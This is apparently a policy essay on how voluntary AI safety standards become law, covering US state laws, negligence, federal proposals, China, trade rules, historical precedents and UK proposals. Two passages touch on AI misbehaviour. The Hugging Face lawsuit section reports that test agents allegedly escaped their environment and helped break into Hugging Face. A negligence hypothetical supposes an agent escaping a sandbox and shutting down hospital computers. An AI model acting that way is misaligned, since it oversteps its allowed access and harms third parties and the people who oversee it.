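The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" standards, so officials would have better grounds to reject a one-sentence answer. Each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules to implement the law. The office could probably specify what developers must disclose about the standards they use, but a rule that made one standard compulsory would invite a lawsuit, because the law is mainly about disclosure. The state opened its registration portal for developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

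Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires developers to describe how they use standards, and it adds a compulsory annual audit from January 1, 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit requirement is much stricter than the industry's Joint Commitment, but the auditor checks only compliance with the Act.

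Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike accountants, auditors of frontier AI safety have no agreed standards of this kind, so whoever writes the first widely accepted ones will influence what the law requires in practice. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be an obvious candidate, but this could create a conflict of interest because those companies are among the ones Illinois wants audited.

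Private standards could also enter these laws through a federal agency. California and New York let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. Suppose the planned authority wrote a reporting procedure, CAISI issued it as guidance, and California designated that guidance. Using the procedure would still be voluntary, but a developer that chose to meet California's rules this way would break the law if it didn't follow the procedure.

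The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that also lets agencies start formal standard setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards. The minimum safety measures could come from industry's own commitments. The objection that rules can't keep up is weak against a requirement that every developer run a biology test before release, because that requirement would still make sense in five years.

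### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company that follows a specified standard. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as building AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It offers a defence to a company that "substantially" complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, which applies the agency's risk management framework to generative AI (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Another nationally or internationally recognised framework also qualifies.

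Lawyers read the defence differently. DLA Piper lists compliance with the framework as a separate ground. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says the protection covers only violations that the company discovers itself, for example through testing or a risk review. The narrower reading seems better, because the quoted clause ends by mentioning "an internal review process", which makes little sense as part of a general exemption. On that reading, a company might be protected if its own review found that an engineer had built a discriminatory hiring tool, but would not be if it first heard about the tool from the attorney general.

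Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's framework, so it isn't tied to one edition as federal incorporation is, but the state gives up some control. In 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Such a revision can change what earns protection in Texas without a vote in the state legislature.

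Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The state postponed that law to June 2026 and then rewrote it as SB 26-189, which Faegre Drinker considers substantially less burdensome. A company that paid for ISO/IEC 42001 certification partly to get the defence can't assume the certificate has the same benefit under the new law. The certificate also wouldn't remove the company's liability for discrimination under older state and federal laws, which still apply in full.

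| Law | What it does with standards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers explain how they approach standards and must keep the promises in their frameworks | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but in detail, and a state office can write rules | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus audits under generally accepted auditing standards | Registration starts in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
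| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Following NIST's profile or a similar framework supports a defence | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 supported a defence | Rewritten as SB 26-189 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such defence. Both state that their duties are in addition to any others a company has, so a developer that fully complies can still lose a lawsuit.

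### Industry custom in court

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. Standards mainly help determine what care was reasonable. If every careful company follows a practice, a court will usually treat that as evidence, but not proof, that the practice is reasonable.

The leading authority is a shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving the weather service's broadcast warnings, but neither of these tugs had a working radio. Their owner pointed out that most of the industry didn't supply its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.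 He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand later suggested judging negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the comparison shows how a company could meet its industry's standard and still be negligent.

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in a sandbox that meets the industry standard. The agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, and patients are hurt. A monitoring system that the standard doesn't mention would have cost $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of such an escape from 3% to 1%. If the harm comes to $500 million, the system would have prevented an expected $10 million of harm a year, five times its cost. The patients would have a good argument that the developer should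 have bought the system and that the whole industry was lagging. If the system had cost $15 million a year, the developer would have the better argument, supported by its compliance with the standard.

If the developer had skipped the standard's required check of the sandbox's network connections, the patients could use the standard to show that competitors thought the check necessary and could afford it. They would still have to prove that skipping the check caused their injuries, which it didn't if the agent used a flaw that the check would have missed. The developer could also argue that it had used a better method of its own.

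The patients' case would be easier if a safety regulation had incorporated the standard. In many states, breaking a safety law meant to prevent that kind of injury counts as negligence in itself, or creates a presumption of it.

Courts generally let the medical profession set its own standard of care, so custom protects doctors more than it protects tug owners. AI developers would probably not get the same treatment, because AI engineering is not a licensed profession with its own established rules.

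### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

A pending case over AI agents shows how published safety documents can matter even without a negligence claim. On September 29, 2026, the day six companies signed the Joint Commitment, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

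LASST alleges that OpenAI tested an unreleased model's hacking skills without the filters it uses on public models. Agents got out of the test environment, and OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on July 5 but resumed testing two days later. On July 10 and 11, about 700 agents allegedly helped break into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

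The claims rest on California's computer crime law, so LASST doesn't have to show that OpenAI fell below industry custom. It does have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as that law requires. LASST relies on a section of the state's civil code, in force since January, that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But that section doesn't prove what OpenAI knew. LASST also has to show that it was injured itself, and cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the breach. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages.

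Much of the complaint draws on a technical report that OpenAI published in August and on METR's independent report about the same events. A company that follows the norm of disclosing incidents therefore gives evidence to people who may sue it. A voluntary disclosure standard would make the most open company the easiest to sue, while a compulsory one would spread the legal risk more fairly. California and New York reduce the risk by exempting developers' incident reports from public records laws, but the public then learns less.

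If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a court would ask what care was reasonable in July. The Joint Commitment's promise to stop models from hacking came too late to be evidence of industry custom then, but a plaintiff could cite it in a case about a breach in 2027.

A company's public claims about safety can also create liability as advertising. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's law on deceptive trade practices, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous advice (EPIC (2026)). A state could try the same argument against a company that falsely advertises compliance with a standard. In September, Florida also sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A judge who granted it would need some definition of adequate oversight, and an established auditing standard would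 be a natural source.

### Where federal law stands

A federal law could override all the state provisions, but attempts to pass one have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. "Standard" here means a uniform legal rule, not a technical specification. The order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to pass a law. If it got rid of SB 53, developers would no longer have a legal duty to explain which industry standards they use, and federal law has no equivalent requirement.

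Another executive order, in early June 2026, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. It doesn't turn an industry standard into law, but it may influence standards, since a developer that expects CAISI to run a certain test will probably run a similar one first. Latham & Watkins notes that if the administration later adopted a federal framework with audits and incident reporting, following it might also satisfy Illinois's requirements.

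The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. The draft has no legal force, and its sponsors can change it before they introduce a bill. The final bill's effect on industry standards would depend heavily on whether it names particular standards, lets an agency choose them, or leaves the choice to companies. It would matter just as much whether any override of state law waits until the federal standards are ready.

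The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about OpenAI's June proposal, which would override state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI wants compulsory testing by CAISI before release and annual outside audits based on common standards. But CAISI would develop many of the test methods later, together with the companies it tests. There is still no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far an AI system can improve itself. If Congress overrode the state laws first, they could be gone for years before the new rules worked.

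CAISI also couldn't block a release under OpenAI's plan, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The testing requirement would therefore have almost no effect if the agency were slow or underfunded. The plan gives industry less protection from liability than Texas law does, because it proposes no blanket safe harbour for severe harms.

Congress is unlikely to settle this soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the House AI task force's recommendations "rendered obsolete" by newer technology. For now, industry standards in the United States get most of their legal weight from state laws and the courts.

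### China's state-directed standards

According to Kerry, China's Standardization Administration leads the standards system, ministries organise the work in their own sectors, and companies do much of the drafting. Mandatory national standards, which bind anyone they cover, have numbers beginning with "GB", while those of recommended standards begin with "GB/T".

China's main committee for AI safety standards is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee's members include state institutes, universities and companies, and since 2016 it has admitted some foreign firms, such as Microsoft, to its working groups.

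Chinese standards labeled as recommended can be close to mandatory in practice. In February 2024, TC260 published basic security requirements for generative AI services. This was formally only a technical document, but it set out what should be covered in the security assessment that companies had to pass before offering a chatbot to the public. A company that ignored it could have been denied permission to launch. The document later became the basis of GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard with pass marks for safe answers and refusals.

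The labelling of AI-generated content shows how companies can help draft a rule that binds them. In September 2024 the Chinese authorities published draft rules and a draft standard together. The final rules, issued by the internet regulator and three other agencies, set out who must label content, and the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out how to label it. Both took effect on September 1, 2025.

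Each label has text for people to read and metadata for machines to read. On an image, the text must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, so a 1,000-by-800-pixel image needs letters at least 40 pixels high. In the file's metadata, the provider records its name, a reference number, and the fact that AI generated the content. A platform that receives the file checks the metadata and labels the post accordingly. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI content.

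Companies' engineers had useful knowledge because one firm's social network has to read the metadata that another firm's image generator writes, and engineers at both firms know which formats survive uploading and compression. Companies could influence the format and the size of the label, but not the decision to require labels, which the state had already made. Critics of European standard setting want a similar division of labour, in which public authorities decide the policy and technical experts work out the method.

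It was also fast. The duty began about a year after the public drafts, whereas JTC 21 took about three years to deliver its first standard for the AI Act. Many companies in the United States and Europe have adopted Content Credentials for a similar purpose, but they can leave the scheme at any time.

A serious drawback of the Chinese system is that the state also decides what "safe" means, with little independent check. TC260's requirements for chatbots list risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, but the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A chatbot could fail the test by answering a historical question honestly. Chinese test methods may still be useful in other countries, but those countries would first have to separate the measurement from the political content.

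### The trade rule on international standards

Countries writing their own AI rules also have to consider trade law. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that adopts a technical regulation must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for it. A technical regulation is a compulsory rule about a product's characteristics or how it is made, so a mandatory Chinese standard can qualify. If the rule follows the international standard, it is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

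Peru used the rule in 2002 to win a case against the European Union, which had allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines", and the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU had not used that standard as a basis for its regulation.

Governments may depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health, safety or national security. They would probably cite one of these objectives for most frontier AI rules. The EU could defend its decision not to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 by arguing that the standard addresses risks to an organisation's objectives and is therefore a poor means of protecting other people. China would have a weaker defence if ISO published a standard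 for labelling AI content and China kept an incompatible format without a technical reason.

The standard also has to come from an organisation open to national bodies from all WTO members, such as ISO or the IEC. In a 2012 ruling on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that a standard was not international because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. A standard from the Frontier Model Forum or the planned American authority would probably not count as international, however many companies followed it, unless a body such as ISO adopted it.

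The agreement covers goods, however, and most people use frontier models as an online service. A separate WTO agreement on services has weaker language on international standards. Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses before a panel can therefore often stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal.

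## Whether industry standards tend to become the basis of law

European, American and Chinese AI laws all rely on standards in some way, but this doesn't show that a voluntary standard has a good chance of becoming law. Most laws could rely on standards even if most standards never became law. Suppose a government passes 50 safety laws, 45 of them each based on a different standard, and the industries concerned have written 1,000 standards. Then 90% of the laws rest on a standard, but only 4.5% of the standards became law. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that ISO alone had more than 24,000 standards by 2023.

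A safety standard and the law on the same subject can end up related in four ways:

- The law adopts the standard, by copying it, naming it or making people follow it.
- The law departs from the standard, usually because legislators think it too weak.
- The standard stands in for a law that never comes.
- The law comes first and calls for a standard to fill in the details.

An industry can go through several of these in turn.

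A law can come after a standard without being based on it. US law came to cover most of the activities in the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, for example, but legislators may have taken nothing from the code. Shared wording is better evidence of influence than timing, especially if it includes details that legislators would be unlikely to choose independently. Other evidence could include officials' records of why they chose a text, or a neighbouring state that legislated without the standard and ended up with a different law.

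### Boilers

Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* reports that 300 to 400 boilers exploded each year in the early 1900s, killing 400 to 500 people annually. One of the worst explosions destroyed the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on March 10, 1905, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts then appointed a five-man board, which published the state's boiler rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME had published a code for testing boilers in 1884, but for more than twenty years no state made anything like it law.

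Ohio, Michigan and other states followed with their own rules, and manufacturers found it difficult and expensive to satisfy them all. In 1911 ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a common code. According to ASME, a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it. Massachusetts law therefore probably influenced the code before any law drew on it. ASME published the code in 1915.

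California provides the clearest evidence of the ASME code's influence. The state's Industrial Accident Commission consulted manufacturers, boiler users, insurers and unions, held public hearings, and issued boiler orders that took effect on January 1, 1917. The orders reprinted the entire code, with changes only for boilers already in use.

Some western manufacturers had feared that the code would let eastern companies dominate the market. Instead, Cook says, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. Wartime demand may explain part of the increase.

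Massachusetts, which still used its own rules in 1919, can be roughly compared with the seven or more other states that had adopted the ASME code for new boilers by 1921. Both sets of rules required a safety factor of 5 for new boilers, meaning that a boiler should withstand about five times its working pressure. The states would therefore probably have had strict boiler laws without ASME, but those laws might have differed from one another. State rules varied more for old boilers. For one common type, Massachusetts required a factor of 6 once the boiler was over 20 years old, California 5.5 and Missouri only 4.5.

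Public officials soon became part of the private system. Seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919, and one of them described it as "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". The board gained a seat on that committee in 1921. According to ASME, 49 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code by law by the early 2000s.

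### Electricity

Electric utilities began writing voluntary operating guides in 1962. After a blackout cut off 30 million people in 1965, they founded a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to coordinate such rules. NERC's *Milestones* reports that a 1977 blackout in New York led Congress to let the government propose voluntary standards, but the government never proposed any. The rules were still voluntary in 1992, when NERC's own board said that compliance should be mandatory.

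In 1999 NERC's board approved a draft law that would create a self-regulator under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The electricity industry had good reason to want one, because one careless utility can black out its neighbours and growing competition had made peer pressure less reliable. Several bills included the draft law, but Congress passed none of them.

On August 14, 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Investigators found at least seven violations of NERC's voluntary rules (Taipei Times, 2004). Ontario had made those rules mandatory the year before, but it lost power too, because its grid was connected to American utilities that could ignore them. NERC's chief executive later said that voluntary guidelines "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough" (quoted in ElectricNet, 2007).

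Congress passed the law in August 2005, using NERC's language "almost verbatim", according to FERC lawyers First and Faugust (2025) in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. The industry had settled on the wording four years before the blackout, so the blackout can't explain what the law said, though it probably explains why Congress passed it.

That draft law set up the regulator, but the technical standards were accepted less readily. NERC submitted 107 of them, and in 2007 FERC approved 83 and put 24 on hold. It ordered changes to 56 of the approved standards, leaving only 27, about a quarter of the total, approved as submitted. Since June 18, 2007, companies that violate an approved standard have faced fines of up to $1 million a day.

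### When the law overtakes a code

The professional body for American accountants used to write the standards for auditing public companies, and accounting firms reviewed each other's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which took the power to write these standards away from the profession and gave it to a new board supervised by the SEC. The board could also inspect and discipline firms. The Act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited.

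But the new board had no standards of its own yet, so in 2003 it adopted the profession's existing ones as an interim measure. Even when a law takes power away from an industry, regulators may have to start with the industry's standards.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in electricity. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through devices called inverters, and a minor fault could make many of them stop supplying power at once. NERC published voluntary guidance on this problem. In 2023 FERC decided the guidance was inadequate and ordered binding standards, using powers it already had, without waiting for a new statute or another major blackout. NERC also lowered the size at which these facilities have to register, and expected the change to bring in about 97.5% of those connected to the main grid.

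### Video-game ratings

Video-game ratings took the place of a law. Shortly before a December 9, 1993 Senate hearing on violent games, game companies announced that they had agreed in principle on a common rating system. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill on February 3, 1994, to create a federal commission to oversee ratings (Harris, 2019, *Part 2*). In March, an industry representative told senators that companies with over 60% of the market supported a common system and that Walmart would stock only rated games. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) began rating games that September. The threat of regulation then faded, according to ESRB's *Part 4*.

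*The Ratings Game, Part 3* points out that some companies had been working on ratings for months before the senators became interested, so the bill wasn't the only cause. The threat of a law probably did more to make rival companies accept one system than to give them the idea of ratings.

The video game industry's voluntary ratings later helped defeat a law. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), mainly because games are protected speech. It also found that the ratings already met parents' needs "to a large extent". Laws that restrict speech must pass a very demanding test, so a voluntary scheme would be much less of an obstacle to a law on, say, boiler pressure.

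### From expert networks to law

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe a common American route to safety law in their essay *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* ("TAI" is transformative AI). Loose networks of industry experts first converge on good practices. A private standards body turns some of these practices into standards, the government writes some of the standards into law, and international bodies try to harmonise them across countries.

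Electricity fits this pattern fairly well, since utilities had informal guides, then an industry council, then a law. But the last two steps overlapped, because Ontario made the rules mandatory three years before Congress acted. Boilers fit less well. Engineers had a testing code early on, but Massachusetts wrote compulsory rules before ASME wrote its construction code. Games had competing company ratings and then a common system, but the process stopped there.

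The essay allows for this, because its third step assumes that the government passes a suitable law. In the boiler and electricity cases, that happened only after a disaster. O'Keefe and colleagues also say that they don't defend the route as the best one, and that in Europe the law often comes first. Their main claim is that private standards are one of the main sources of compulsory safety measures. The boiler and electricity cases support that claim, but a company can't infer from it how likely its own standard is to become law.

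AI has already produced examples of all four outcomes.

| AI example | Outcome so far | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law adopts industry practice | Large developers must now publish the kind of safety framework some already had |
| ISO/IEC 42001 in the EU | Law departs from the standard | The Commission judged it insufficient for the AI Act |
| Joint Commitment of September 2026 | Pledge stands in for law | No federal statute requires the same controls and audits |
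| Model testing by Britain's AI Security Institute | Voluntary access stands in for law | Developers have no legal duty to provide their models |
| EN 18286 | Law comes first | The Commission requested it to support the AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Law comes first | It spells out duties in the Act, though it borrows from company policies |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law comes first | It requires audits under standards that nobody has yet agreed on |
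| China's labelling standard | Law comes first | The state decided to require labels and companies helped specify them |

The law came first in half of these eight cases, though they aren't a random sample. SB 53 is the only case of adoption, and it adopted the practice of publishing a framework without setting any of the thresholds in it. So far, AI companies have influenced the form of the law more than how much risk it allows.

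### Why the record may mislead

People remember the standards that succeeded. Engineers still celebrate the boiler code because nearly every state adopted it, while a code that everyone ignored would have left few records. The organisations involved also tell much of the history themselves. ASME and NERC published chronologies, and the ESRB asked Harris to write its story for its 25th anniversary. Lieberman's later praise for the ratings, which GameSpot quoted, came in an ESRB anniversary announcement.

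Accidents can make a standard look more influential than it was. A disaster may lead engineers to write a standard and legislators to pass a law, even if neither group pays much attention to the other. The Brockton explosion did both. California's reprinted code and Congress's use of NERC's draft are therefore better evidence of influence than the dates alone.

Companies also choose what to standardise, and they tend to choose rules they could accept as law. The game industry, for example, offered to label violent games rather than limit the violence in them. If a law later matches an industry standard, the reason may be that the same companies lobbied for both. In electricity, NERC wrote both the voluntary rules and the draft statute, so it is hard to separate the influence of its standards from that of its lobbying.

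The few cases here show that a standard can become the basis of law, but not how often this happens. A fairer test would follow every safety standard published in, say, 1990 for thirty years, including the forgotten ones.

### Does an early standard become a ceiling?

A weak early standard could do harm if legislators adopt it and then fail to update it. Something similar happened with US limits on workplace chemicals. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted exposure limits for several hundred substances, mostly from a list that a private association of hygienists had published in 1968. OSHA tried to update the limits in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down the whole update in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992) because the agency had not justified each limit separately. Most of the old limits remained in force for decades. Speakers at the workshops that Narayanan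 and colleagues describe said that a new OSHA rule can take 10 to 12 years.

Even a regulator that sees the problem can struggle to fix it. In 2006, FERC warned NERC not to submit standards that reflected only the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice. FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular danger by a deadline, but it can't write the standard itself. NERC had said most standards would take 12 months, but they took almost 22 on average. Three years after FERC ordered its first round of more than 330 changes, NERC had dealt with only about 15% of them. In one project, industry voters had delayed a change indefinitely by rejecting it in ballots, so in 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures.

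O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a written standard gives everyone a "floor" against which to judge developers, even if it never becomes law. It also gives legislators a text to work from. When FERC reviewed NERC's standards, it could list hundreds of specific faults because it had a text to criticise. FERC approved most of the flawed standards while ordering improvements, so companies had to follow imperfect rules instead of none.

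The boiler code shows that an early standard needn't stay weak. Its first edition had 114 small pages, and by 2001 it had more than 16,000 larger ones. California updated its law as the code changed, adopting the 1924 edition when it first revised the state's boiler orders. Such updates were easier because boilers changed much more slowly than AI models do.

A more basic difficulty, raised in a comment under the essay, is that standards are good at spreading practices from the leading companies to everyone else but rarely change what the leaders do. In most industries that is useful because the laggards are the most dangerous. In frontier AI, the leaders build the models that cause the most concern, so a standard based on their current practice might not require them to do anything new.

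The lock-in argument justifies care in how a law uses a standard, but it is a weak reason not to write one. In electricity and workplace safety, problems arose because the rules were hard to revise once they were binding. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting states or regulators set stricter requirements than the standard, and by giving a public agency the power to replace a weak rule. Thomas's proposed supervisor for AI could write its own rule if the industry failed to. With that power, FERC would have spent much less time waiting for the industry to write rules.

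### British MPs ask for legal powers

Britain has relied on developers' cooperation since it founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, developers agreed to let the institute test models before release. By the following spring, MPs were worried by reports that the institute couldn't get access to some models, according to Computer Weekly. The Commons science committee asked the next government to name developers that didn't submit their models, and to be ready to legislate if existing regulators lacked the necessary powers, Wired-Gov reported.

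In July 2025, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister replied in *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The breach of Hugging Face a year later increased the pressure on the government, and the science committee's chair asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In a separate letter on September 23, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

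The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, goes much further than the 2024 proposal to name uncooperative companies. It praises the institute's work but points out that the institute isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

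The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds
2. legal powers to get access to models
3. independent verification of safety claims
4. controls on training, containment and internal use
5. evidence of safety before release
6. compulsory incident reporting
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights
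9. liability and redress
10. protection for whistleblowers

Companies have already made voluntary promises on several of these subjects, including outside testing and audits, so a British law could borrow from their practice. But the committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, whereas frontier safety policies leave that decision to the company. A government power to halt deployment would also be new, since a company's promise to stop can't give the state legal authority to make it stop.

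The government isn't bound to accept any of this. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI policy should rest on human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He added that some people in the AI laboratories had told him intervention was needed. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the principles echoed the committee's report, but they don't give the institute a right to see a model. If a bill follows, the industry's influence would appear in its definitions, particularly if it lets each developer set its own threshold for unacceptable risk.
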